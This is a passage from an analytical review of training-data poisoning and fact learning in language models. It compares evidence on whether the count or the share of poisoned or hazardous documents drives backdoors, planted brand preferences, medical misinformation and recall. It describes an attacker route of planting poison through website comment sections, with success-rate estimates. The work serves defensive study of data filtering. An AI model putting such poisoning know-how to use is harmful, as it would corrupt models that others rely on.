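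This result supports the view that the fraction matters, but less firmly than the main comparison rules out the count. The extra run used one random seed and 4,000 of the prompts, which gives each rate a standard error of about 0.6 points, so chance could account for the gap between 18.8% and 20.0%. The run also can't be compared with a model trained for as long on no unsafe images. The rate for the model without unsafe images fell from about 18% at 50,000 steps to about 16% at 100,000, where Friedrich and colleagues stopped. If it would have kept falling, a flat rate at a proportion of 0.6% could hide a growing effect of the unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues claim only that the proportion is what matters at a fixed training budget.

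### From images to text

The model produced unsafe images for 16.6% of the prompts even with no flagged images in its training data. To check whether unsafe images that LlavaGuard had missed could be the cause, Friedrich and colleagues retrained the model on images that all four of their classifiers labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the corpus, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. Training on real photographs that LlavaGuard labeled safe raised the rate to 23.1%. Replacing the prompt encoder with a version trained for safety lowered it to 9.6%. The researchers conclude that the model can compose unsafe pictures out of harmless parts, much as someone who has seen people and blood can imagine an injured person.

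This makes it risky to apply the result to hazardous knowledge in text. The image model could already produce unsafe images, and the unsafe training data changed how often it did so. A developer who filters out papers on enhancing pathogens mainly wants to know whether the model can describe a method at all. Learning a particular laboratory protocol also differs from learning to draw a nude figure, because thousands of different images teach roughly the same thing about nude figures. Friedrich and colleagues found that the effect varied with the type of content even among images. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe images in the original corpus but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that the unsafe images added, while nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points.

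The fractions tested were also far higher than those a text filter leaves behind. The lowest non-zero fraction was 0.6%, several thousand times the share that 250 documents had in Souly and colleagues' largest corpus. Extrapolating the fitted curve to a fraction of 0.001% gives an effect of about 0.003 percentage points, but no data support the curve at such low fractions. Finally, the effect appeared only on adversarial prompts. On the 1,000 safe prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe.

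### Planted preferences at fixed rates

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned language models at much lower rates. They wanted to know whether an attacker could get text into a training corpus by posting comments on other people's websites. In a sample of crawled pages, 3.4% had comment sections. Text extraction kept 72% of planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with surviving comments passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus.

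To test the effect of such comments, Graf and colleagues trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter. The poison was short questions and answers that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of rivals, they repeated 40 questions and answers until these made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. They then tested the models on 20 new ones, measuring how often a model gave the answer with the favoured name a higher probability than the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained without the poison did so 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added. The last column gives the increase after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example conversations to follow requests.

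| Model | Corpus tokens | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 6 billion | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 10.4 billion | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

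If the fraction alone determined the result, the shift would be the same for every model in a column. It is nearly the same at 0.1%, but the effect there seems to have reached a ceiling of about 20 points. At 0.001%, where the effect has room to grow, the shift almost quadruples from the smallest model to the largest. The amount of poison grows 20-fold over the same range, from 26,000 tokens to 520,000, because corpus size is proportional to model size. More poison, a larger model or both could explain the increase, so the design doesn't separate the effects of count and fraction.

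Some models in the table saw similar amounts of poison at rates ten times apart. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million one at 0.001% both saw somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens, and their preferences shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, which looks like a count effect. The 150-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 1.3-billion one at 0.001% both saw between 500,000 and 600,000, but the smaller model shifted by 16.0 points and the larger by only 11.2. Dilution probably had some effect in this second pair, because larger models usually learn more from the same poison, as Bowen and colleagues found in fine-tuning.

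Instruction tuning removed most of the preference, although none of the example conversations dealt with the planted claims. At a rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. After tuning, the rate made little difference in the largest model, which kept a shift of two to four points at all three rates.

### Medical misinformation

In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical claims in The Pile, a public training corpus. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an overview of such risks, misinformation making up 0.001% of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. Because this result is for a single rate, it is compatible with either the number or the fraction of false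 documents determining the effect.

The proportion of false articles in the whole corpus doesn't show how much of the material on each topic is false. In the supplement to their study, Alber and colleagues counted how often The Pile mentions each medical concept, including those they did not attack. Terms for depression, stroke and blood pressure are among the most common, and the names of particular drugs are among the rarest. The same number of false articles, making up the same share of the corpus, might therefore be a negligible part of what it contains about depression but a large part of what it contains about a rarely mentioned drug.

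### Damage to unrelated text

Poison can also make a model worse at predicting text that has nothing to do with it. Halder and colleagues measured this in language models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They poisoned the training data with conversations in which a trigger was followed by either gibberish or French, and for each poisoned model they trained a clean one of the same size on the same schedule. They then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text. For a poison rate ε, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, was close to a power law:

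Δ ≈ C · ε^a

The fitted exponent *a* is not a whole number, which Halder and colleagues show is surprising. Suppose the clean model sits at the bottom of a bowl, where height represents its error on clean text. A little poison shifts the point where training settles by a distance proportional to ε. The bowl is almost flat near the bottom, so the error rises only with the square of that distance. One tenth of the poison should then increase the error by one hundredth as much, which corresponds to *a* = 2. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the training objective changes smoothly with the poison rate (technically, is analytic) and the clean model is at its optimum. If training stops short of the optimum, the error can include a term proportional to ε, but smoothness still rules out fractional powers.

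They propose that the smoothness breaks down because much of what there is to learn is in rare examples, and training for a limited time captures only part of it. In a simplified, exactly solvable regression model, the exponent depends on the amount of clean data. Let *q* describe how quickly extreme values become rare, so that they are more common when *q* is smaller. The exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2) when clean data are scarce relative to the number of features the model has to learn, and 2 − 2/*q* when they are plentiful. At *q* = 2, cutting the poison rate tenfold reduces the damage to about a third if clean data are scarce and to a tenth if they are plentiful.

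When data is scarce, each feature has only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned one can outweigh them. The poison rate then determines how many features are corrupted, but hardly affects how badly each one is corrupted. When data is plentiful, every feature has many clean and many poisoned examples, and the poison affects each feature in proportion to the poisoned share of its examples.

The experiments don't show whether count or fraction matters. At any one point in training, models of the same size had processed the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned tokens was proportional to the rate. Later in training, a model had seen more poison at the same rate, and both *C* and *a* had changed, so the rate alone doesn't determine the damage. Halder and colleagues also used higher poisoning rates than backdoor researchers do, and they warn that the law may not extend to very low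 rates. General damage is probably a minor concern for a developer who filters hazardous text, because a well-written paper on pathogens that gets past the filter is unlikely to harm a model's predictions the way gibberish does.

### Clean text that competes with the poison

The contrast between plentiful and scarce clean data suggests why the count matters more in some experiments and the fraction in others. A trigger phrase occurs only in poisoned documents, so adding clean text gives the model no counterexamples in which something else follows the trigger. But if clean documents contain the same prompt as poisoned ones and follow it with a different response, the model is trained on conflicting examples, and their ratio should matter.

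Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, give a formula that makes this precise, although they use it to analyse when filtering helps and do not discuss triggers. They suppose that a large, fully trained model answers a prompt *x* by taking a vote among its training examples, in which each example counts according to its similarity to *x*:

P(y | x) = (total similarity of the examples with answer y) ÷ (total similarity of all examples)

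Suppose that *B* poisoned documents give a bad answer and *C* clean ones give a good answer, and that *s*_B and *s*_C are their average similarities to the prompt. The probability of the bad answer is then

B · s_B ÷ (B · s_B + C · s_C)

For a prompt with the trigger, *s*_C is close to zero, and the model gives the bad answer however large *C* becomes. For a prompt that clean text also addresses, if the similarities are equal, the model gives the bad answer 20% of the time with 250 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones. If the corpus grows tenfold and the clean documents on the subject grow with it, the probability falls to 2.4%, and restoring it to 20% takes 2,500 poisoned documents. The number of poisoned documents needed therefore stays constant for the trigger (*a* = 0 in S\* ∝ T^a) but grows in proportion to the corpus when clean text addresses the same prompt (*a* = 1).

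The formula leaves out how a model learns an answer. Taken literally, it implies that one poisoned document would be enough to implant a backdoor, but in practice 100 were too few. A more realistic account would be that the model needs some number of training steps on the poisoned material to learn the association, and competition with clean text then determines how often the association prevails. This account is an inference from the formula and the poisoning experiments, and neither group proposes it.

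Several results fit the explanation that proportion matters when clean examples teach a different response to similar inputs. Pallakonda and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples determined whether an agent learned a triggered action, while their proportion affected how often it misbehaved on ordinary requests, for which clean examples taught other behavior. The image experiments also fit, because an adversarial prompt for a street fight resembles many harmless pictures of streets and people as well as some violent ones, so the share of violent pictures should affect what the model draws.

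Mohri and colleagues provide a more direct test, though they designed the experiment to study the value of low-quality text. They trained models on 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and added documents with their words in random order. A model with 15 million parameters became worse at predicting ordinary text, but a model with 330 million parameters became better with enough training, even when two thirds of its data were scrambled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large enough model can tell scrambled documents from ordinary ones and so keeps what it learns from each separate. The model cannot do this when predicting a document's first token, because nothing has yet shown which kind of document it is. When they measured only first-token predictions, the benefit of the scrambled text disappeared. As the argument predicts, the scrambled text harmed predictions only where both kinds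 of text shared the same prompt and the model could not tell them apart.

Other results are harder to explain by competition between answers. The web contains plenty of text comparing Boeing with Airbus, which competed with the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted. At a constant dose of 0.001%, the ratio of planted to natural text should have stayed about the same as the corpus grew, and so should the shift in preference, but the shift almost quadrupled. The increase in model size may explain this, or the smaller doses may have been too small for the models to learn from. Wei and colleagues found that a model remembers an inserted password less well when the corpus is larger, even though no clean document gives a different password, so competition between answers can't be the only way clean text weakens what a model has learned.

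### Contradictory answers in one corpus

Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough documents saying Copenhagen is the capital of France will get the capital wrong, but they did not test this. To estimate how common such errors are in web text, they searched a web crawl for documents matching a set of exam questions and had a language model judge whether the documents supported or contradicted the correct answers. In medical genetics, an average of 2.8 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. In the three other subjects they checked, the ratio of contradicting to supporting documents was even lower.

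Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on a corpus containing 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct worked solution and one incorrect one. Krestnikov compared the probability that the model gave to the correct solution with the combined probability of all the wrong solutions that the program that generated the errors could have written. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the total of the two.

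When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the models came close to that. The correct solutions received between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. Because shorter texts are automatically more probable, Krestnikov also compared only solutions of equal length, and the correct ones then received between 46.7% and 49.3%. When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions 59%, while the smaller ones showed no such preference. In another corpus, a single rule corrupted only the first multiplication of each solution, and the correct solutions received 55.6% even though the error was consistent.

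These results support the idea that a model gives each contradictory answer a probability roughly proportional to its share of the relevant text, but favors the correct answer when the errors have no pattern. If so, a false claim about a drug that many websites repeat in the same form would keep a probability closer to its share of the text than scattered mistakes would. But each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, which fixed both the number and the proportion of errors, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters.

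A more informative experiment would plant a fixed number of false documents on a subject, then enlarge the corpus with either accurate documents on the same subject or unrelated text. If competition explains the split, the accurate documents should weaken the false belief and the unrelated text should have little effect. Poisoning experiments have mostly added unrelated text, and the image experiments changed the amount of everything at once.

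If the argument is right, hazardous documents' share of the whole corpus is a poor measure even where proportion matters, because the relevant comparison is with other text on the same subject. The biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues deleted a lot of harmless biology along with the hazardous papers. A hazardous document that survives such a filter has fewer harmless documents on related topics to offset it, so it could influence the model's answers more than its tiny share of the corpus suggests. The experiments have not tested this inference either.

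## Observed curves of fact frequency against recall

Most hazardous documents that a filter misses are ordinary text that nobody wrote to manipulate a model. A developer's main worry is that the model will learn the facts in them. Researchers can study how existing models learn harmless facts by counting the training documents that mention each fact, testing whether a model recalls it, and plotting recall against the count.

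### Counting the documents behind a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, plotted such curves for whole pretraining corpora. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over five corpora with 2.1 terabytes of text in total. They took trivia questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and identified the main entity in each question and in its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?" these are Dante Alighieri and Florence. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both entities.

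A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. They found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. The count of relevant documents is therefore about three times the number that give the answer. If this proportion is the same for rare and common facts, the overcount shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its slope.

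Simpler counts work less well. When the two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them did not predict whether a model would answer correctly. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) uses a stricter method and counts a fact only where both names occur in the same sentence.

### About ten points for each tenfold increase

Kandpal and colleagues showed each model four example questions with answers, then asked it a test question without giving it any documents to consult. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents in the training data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. That is a gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

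On such a slope, halving the number of documents lowers recall by only 3 points. A filter that removes 98% of the documents about a fact, a 50-fold reduction, would lower recall by about 17 points.

Model size also had a large effect. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version. For rare facts, with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy on Natural Questions rose with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people who had the source text in front of them. That is over five million times the size of the largest model they tested, so the estimate is mainly useful as an indication of how slowly accuracy on rare facts improves with model size.

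### Are rare questions simply harder?

Recall could rise with frequency because questions about obscure subjects are harder, whatever the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested this using the human answers in Natural Questions, where five people each answered the same question with the relevant Wikipedia text at hand. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. The models also did better on rare questions than on common ones when the prompt included the right paragraph. The rare questions are therefore no harder to understand, but their answers could still be harder to remember, because both tests measured only reading.

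A retraining experiment gives more direct evidence. Kandpal and colleagues sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document relevant to them from the C4 corpus, which removed about 30% of it. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest and compared it with one trained on all of C4. The model trained on the reduced corpus did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Its training was also 30% shorter, which may explain a little of the drop, but the loss of the relevant documents was probably the main cause.

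Deleting the relevant documents made little difference on questions that had only a few of them, because both models did poorly. This matters for a filtered corpus, where few documents about any one fact should remain. Some correct answers at the low end of a recall curve may come from guessing or from documents that the entity linker missed. But with 100 questions in each range, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few points.

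The deletions reduced both the number and the fraction of relevant documents to zero, so the experiment shows that the documents matter, but not whether their number or their fraction is responsible.

### What changes when the corpus changes

The curves have a count on the horizontal axis, but within one corpus a fraction fits equally well. To compare corpora, let *n* be the number of relevant documents and *T* the size of the corpus in tokens. With the exponent *a* from S\* ∝ T^a, the straight part of a curve is

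recall = c + b · log₁₀(n / T^a)

If *b* is 10 points, adding unrelated text until the corpus is ten times larger lowers recall by 10*a* points. The loss is zero under the count hypothesis (*a* = 0) and 10 points under the fraction hypothesis (*a* = 1). A difference this small is hard to detect when comparing models that also differ in size, design and data quality.

The fraction of documents about a given fact also varies little between ordinary web corpora. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. A larger web corpus therefore probably contains more documents about almost every fact, in roughly the same proportions. Kandpal and colleagues expect only small gains from a corpus five times larger. At 10 points per tenfold increase, the gain would be 7 points if recall depends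 on the count, and zero if it depends on the fraction.

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) offers a better comparison because its corpus has a very different composition. It trained models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to six passes over English Wikipedia alone, a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. These models correctly answered 66% of questions whose two entities often appear together. Pythia-1.4B, trained on about 300 billion tokens, answered 67% correctly, and OLMo-2-1B, trained on about 4 trillion, answered 74%.

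The larger corpora include Wikipedia, so they contain at least as many documents about each fact, but those documents make up a much smaller share of the text. The Wikipedia models should have scored much higher than Pythia if only the fraction mattered, and clearly lower if only the count mattered. Their scores were close, which suggests that density has some value, though repeated passes and Wikipedia's factual style may explain the result just as well. The larger corpora helped more with rare facts, which account for most of the gap between the Wikipedia models and OLMo-2-1B over all questions (7.4% against 13.9%).

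### Following one model through training

Recall can also be compared across saved checkpoints of a single model. If the training text is in random order, a fact's share of the text stays about the same from one checkpoint to the next, while the number of documents about it that the model has trained on keeps growing.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B, an open model with a searchable corpus, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at checkpoints through 1.7 trillion tokens of training. At the last checkpoint, the probability of recall rose almost linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, with a correlation of 0.93. The relationship was weak after 41 billion tokens but strong by about 125 billion.

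English recall reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely rose after that, although the model went on to see eight times as many documents about each fact. At 10 points per tenfold increase, recall should have risen by about 9 points. Most of the English facts were common, and the model may already have seen enough documents about them, so the plateau isn't clear evidence for the fraction hypothesis. That explanation is less convincing for Arabic, Japanese and Korean, where recall levelled off earlier, typically within 2,000 steps, and at lower levels. The model may have had too little text in those languages to answer well, however often it saw a fact.

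Liu and colleagues also looked for the frequency that best separates recalled from forgotten facts in each language. This threshold was 108 documents in English, about 500 in Chinese and nearly 3,500 in Arabic, all for the same model and corpus. For French and Spanish it was below 20, partly because those languages share many names with English. The model could recall some facts that were rare in one language because it had learned them in English. Counting the remaining documents in only one language could therefore miss much of what the model can learn from.

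Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, provide stronger support for the count. They studied when a model comes to represent a relation, such as a country's capital, linearly, meaning that one simple transformation converts the model's internal representation of "France" into that of "Paris" and works for other countries too. For each OLMo checkpoint, they counted how often pairs of names such as "France" and "Paris" had appeared together in the training text up to that point.

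In OLMo-7B, linear representations formed reliably once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. In OLMo-1B, this took about 4,000 appearances. These thresholds were the same whether the model reached them after 41 billion tokens or 2 trillion, although the same count is a roughly 50 times smaller share of the longer run. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model trained on The Pile, needed about 2,000. The Pile has about 300 billion tokens, so if the threshold were a fixed fraction of the training data, OLMo-7B should have needed well over 10,000.

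This evidence has two weaknesses. The relations that reached 1,000 appearances early were different from those that reached it late, and the common ones may also be easier to learn. A linear representation is also not the same as recall, though the two usually develop together. A model can learn a fact from far fewer than 1,000 appearances. OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time, though stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

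### Curves from newer models

Recent studies still find that recall rises with frequency. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models trained on a public corpus of 97 million educational web pages. They searched the corpus for documents containing the answer to each question, then used another language model to confirm that the surrounding text answered the question. This should exclude many of the chance mentions included in earlier counts. The models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 confirmed documents as on questions with 1 to 5. The 561-million-parameter models answered almost nothing correctly and showed no such rise. On Natural Questions, one of the larger models answered about 20% of questions correctly when the search found at least one supporting document, compared with 0.8% when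 it found none.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models, some of them recent commercial ones. They asked each for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the works existed and the details were right. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. For 16 models of known size, they fitted

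quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here *P* is the number of parameters in billions, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A straight-line fit gives a gain of 8 points per tenfold increase in works, compared with about 11.5 points at the steepest part of the S-curve.

The slope is close to BLOOM's, but the two studies measure different things. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data, and a topic with more papers has more facts to learn as well as more repetition of each one. The formula implies that a model ten times larger would do as well on a topic with about 1/1,600 as many works. Frequency matters much less than model size in this range, so a number of documents that is safe for one model may not be safe for a larger one.

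None of these studies repeats the TriviaQA measurement on a newer model of BLOOM's size, so it is unclear exactly how far the curve has moved. The comparisons by Gottesman and colleagues suggest it has moved upwards. OLMo-2-1B beat the slightly larger and older Pythia-1.4B by 7 points on common facts and by 5 points overall. OLMo-2-1B had trained on about 13 times as much text, so the gain could come from higher counts, better data or both.

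Frequency predicts recall much less well for individual facts than for groups of facts. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, correlated log frequency with accuracy question by question. The correlation was 0.205 for the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and 0.146 for the 32-billion version. In the older Pythia family, it rose with model size, to 0.218. Frequency therefore accounts for only 2% to 5% of the variation in accuracy between questions. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 because they related frequency to the probability of recall, which averages out the differences between individual facts.

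The wording of a question explains some of this variation. In an earlier test with Pythia-12B, Nishida and colleagues replaced the usual name of a person or thing with another, such as Pelé's full name. In 23.7% of cases, the model answered only one of the two versions correctly.

### A gradual slope and a sharp onset

Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250. On BLOOM's curve, the same increase would raise recall by only 4 points. This large apparent difference between learning a backdoor and learning facts comes partly from what the researchers plotted.

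A recall curve averages over thousands of facts, so it can rise gradually even if a model learns each fact abruptly, once the number of documents containing it passes a threshold. This would happen if the threshold varied widely, for example from 20 documents for some facts to 20,000 for others. A slope of 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in documents would then mean that one fact in ten has its threshold within each tenfold range.

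Smith and colleagues explain their S-curve similarly. In their account, a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to represent them, so the facts interfere with each other. The model recalls a fact when its signal, which strengthens with frequency, exceeds this interference. Larger models have less interference and so recall rarer facts. The account doesn't settle whether frequency should mean a count or a fraction.

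The documents also differ in how uniform they are. Every poisoned document taught the same association with the same trigger. Documents relevant to a fact state it in many ways, and only about a third of those that Kandpal and colleagues checked contained enough information to answer the question. The number of documents needed to learn a fact should therefore also vary more from one fact to another. An observational curve can't show how abruptly a model learns any one fact, because each fact has only one frequency in a given corpus.

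When a few hazardous documents remain in the training data, the model might learn a few methods well and the rest not at all. A developer therefore can't infer from a shallow average slope that each document adds a little knowledge of every method.

### From trivia to procedures

A trivia answer is usually a single name, but a laboratory procedure has many steps, and one wrong quantity can ruin it. If a procedure depends on five details and a model recalls each one independently 25% of the time, it gets all five right about 0.1% of the time. If it recalls each one 55% of the time, it gets all five right about 5% of the time. So roughly doubling the recall of each detail would raise success on the whole procedure about fiftyfold. In practice the details are not independent, because one document may supply them all and general knowledge can fill gaps.

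Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, measured how repetition in training data affects a model's recall of everyday procedures. They trained two versions of Olmo 3 (7 billion and 32 billion parameters) on another 10 billion tokens, in which a set of how-to pages appeared between 0 and 10 times. They then asked the models for the procedures and had a language model check the answers for any mistake serious enough to prevent success. The table gives the share of procedures without such a mistake, and the perplexity of the source pages, which falls as a model learns their wording.

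| Times each page appeared | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion: perplexity | 10.4 | 8.5 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion: correct procedures | 14.0% | 17.3% | 15.8% | 15.7% | 16.5% |
| 32 billion: perplexity | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 32 billion: correct procedures | 33.3% | 39.3% | 39.4% | 38.1% | 37.9% |

After each page had appeared ten times in the extra training, the models could predict the pages almost word for word, but they wrote correct procedures slightly less often than after one appearance. The larger model did far better, even on procedures whose pages were not in the extra training. For everyday tasks, general competence seems to matter more than how often a particular page appeared in training.

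This is only partly reassuring about hazardous procedures. A model can work out much of an everyday cooking or repair procedure without the source page, because the web has many pages on similar tasks. Fewer pages describe anything similar to a specialised laboratory method, and its exact parameters may be impossible to guess. Chang and colleagues also repeated the same pages, whereas several papers left in the training data might explain a method in different ways. A model that predicts a page almost perfectly could probably reproduce much of it if a user supplied the opening lines, even if it fails when asked for the procedure in other words.

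Relevant documents are also harder to count for technical knowledge. *Rewriting History* (2025) notes that complex questions may involve several entities or none, so it is hard to find the documents that help answer them by looking for pairs of names. The researchers used text search instead. Name frequency may also predict little when a task relies on reasoning. *MemoReason* (2026) compared how well OLMo-3-7B-Think answered questions about documents with real names and documents with invented ones. The advantage of real names was not clearly related to how often they appeared in the training data (correlation −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero).

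Recall tests can also underestimate what a model has stored. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 on entities that appear only once in its training corpus. The models expressed these rare facts correctly 54% of the time, but a simple classifier trained on their internal activations scored 84%. On questions about events after the training data ended, such a classifier scored only 51% to 64%, so the models had probably retained something from a single appearance. The gap between stored and expressed knowledge was smaller in larger models. A low score on a direct question is therefore weak evidence that a surviving document taught the model nothing.

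How much a model learns from a document may also depend on what it already knows. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained existing models further on updated facts and found that the best predictor of whether a model learned a new fact was how often its subject had appeared in the original training data. Models learned little about rare subjects and never learned some facts at all. A filter that removes harmless biology along with hazardous papers could therefore make any hazardous paper it misses harder to learn from. The argument about competing text implies the opposite, because the same filter removes text that would have diluted the paper's influence. The experiments do not show which effect is larger.

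## Experiments that insert new facts and track forgetting

A recall curve relates the facts a finished model can reproduce to the contents of its training corpus, but it doesn't show how much the model learned from any one document or how long it retained what it learned. To measure that, researchers insert invented facts, which the model can't have already learned, into training at chosen steps and test the model on them as training continues.

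### Following a fact step by step

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted new facts into training data and tracked how models forgot them. They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, adding the passages to the ordinary batches. Each model saw 40 passages once, 40 ten times word for word, and 40 ten times with different wording each time. The repeats were 100 steps apart, or about 420 million tokens. After the first 1,000 steps, training continued for another 1,500 on ordinary text alone.

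Each passage came with 15 unfinished sentences. Five were copied from the passage, five were reworded, and five required the model to combine several of its statements. Chang and colleagues tracked ℓ, the log probability that the model gave to the correct ending. The immediate gain from one exposure is

gain = ℓ(at the peak) − ℓ(just before the exposure)

The peak is the highest value within 50 steps, because the training algorithm spreads the effect of a batch over several updates. The retained share, *t* steps after the last peak, is

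R(t) = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] ÷ [ℓ(at the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

A retained share of 1 means that the model has lost nothing, and 0 means that it is back where it started.

Every exposure raised the probability of the right answer, and later training eroded the gain. The retained share fell in a nearly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the steps elapsed:

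R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −d · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

For the 7-billion-parameter model, *d* was between 0.18 and 0.26 on copied and reworded sentences. The model therefore lost about a fifth to a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and the same amount again between steps 100 and 1,000. According to the fitted lines, it retained roughly 30% of the gain at the end of the 1,500 steps.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion one. Later checkpoints gained no more than earlier ones despite another trillion tokens of training, even when all three trained at the same learning rate. Verbatim repeats produced bigger gains than paraphrases, but the model usually lost those gains faster, and both ended at about the same level. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* reports a more extreme case, in which a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the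 same documents for 100 passes. Its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although it kept its improvement in predicting the documents' wording.

### The learnability threshold

Extending the fitted line to zero gives the point at which the model has lost the whole gain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this was typically around 100 billion tokens, or 24,000 steps. If documents about the fact are further apart than that, the model loses the gain from each one before the next arrives, and never learns the fact however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. This threshold is one reason a model might need to see a fact at a minimum frequency, separate from the threshold frequency that limited capacity imposes.

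An invented example shows why this makes frequency matter. Suppose 100 documents state the same fact at even intervals, *d* is 0.25, the model has completely lost each gain after 10,000 steps, and gains from different documents add together. The last column gives the total gain left at the end of training, one interval after the last document, as a multiple of one fresh gain.

| Training steps | Gap between documents | Share of a gain left when the next document arrives | Total left at the end |
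|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 steps | 75% | 35.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 steps | 50% | 10.5 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 steps | 25% | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 steps | 0% | 0 |

The count is the same in every row, but the total falls from 35.5 to zero, slowly at first. In runs longer than 10,000 steps, documents from early in training contribute nothing, so only the density of recent documents matters. A run of 100,000 steps would need 1,000 documents to reach 10.5 again, as the fraction hypothesis predicts.

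The threshold is an extrapolation, since Chang and colleagues observed 1,500 steps of forgetting and extended the line about 16 times further. They warn that the true threshold may differ from the point where the line reaches zero, and that it probably varies between facts, for instance with the number of related facts in the corpus. They measured only probabilities and did not check whether the model could state the facts in its own words.

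The threshold in tokens depends on batch size. Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment with batches one sixteenth as large. Each exposure then produced a larger gain, but the model forgot faster, and the threshold fell from around 100 billion tokens to around 3 billion. Most of that drop comes from each step containing fewer tokens. Measured in steps, the threshold for verbatim repeats at the middle checkpoint fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. Forgetting seems to depend more on the number of updates than on the amount of text, so a developer who enlarges the batches along with the corpus should see less forgetting.

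### Longer records of forgetting

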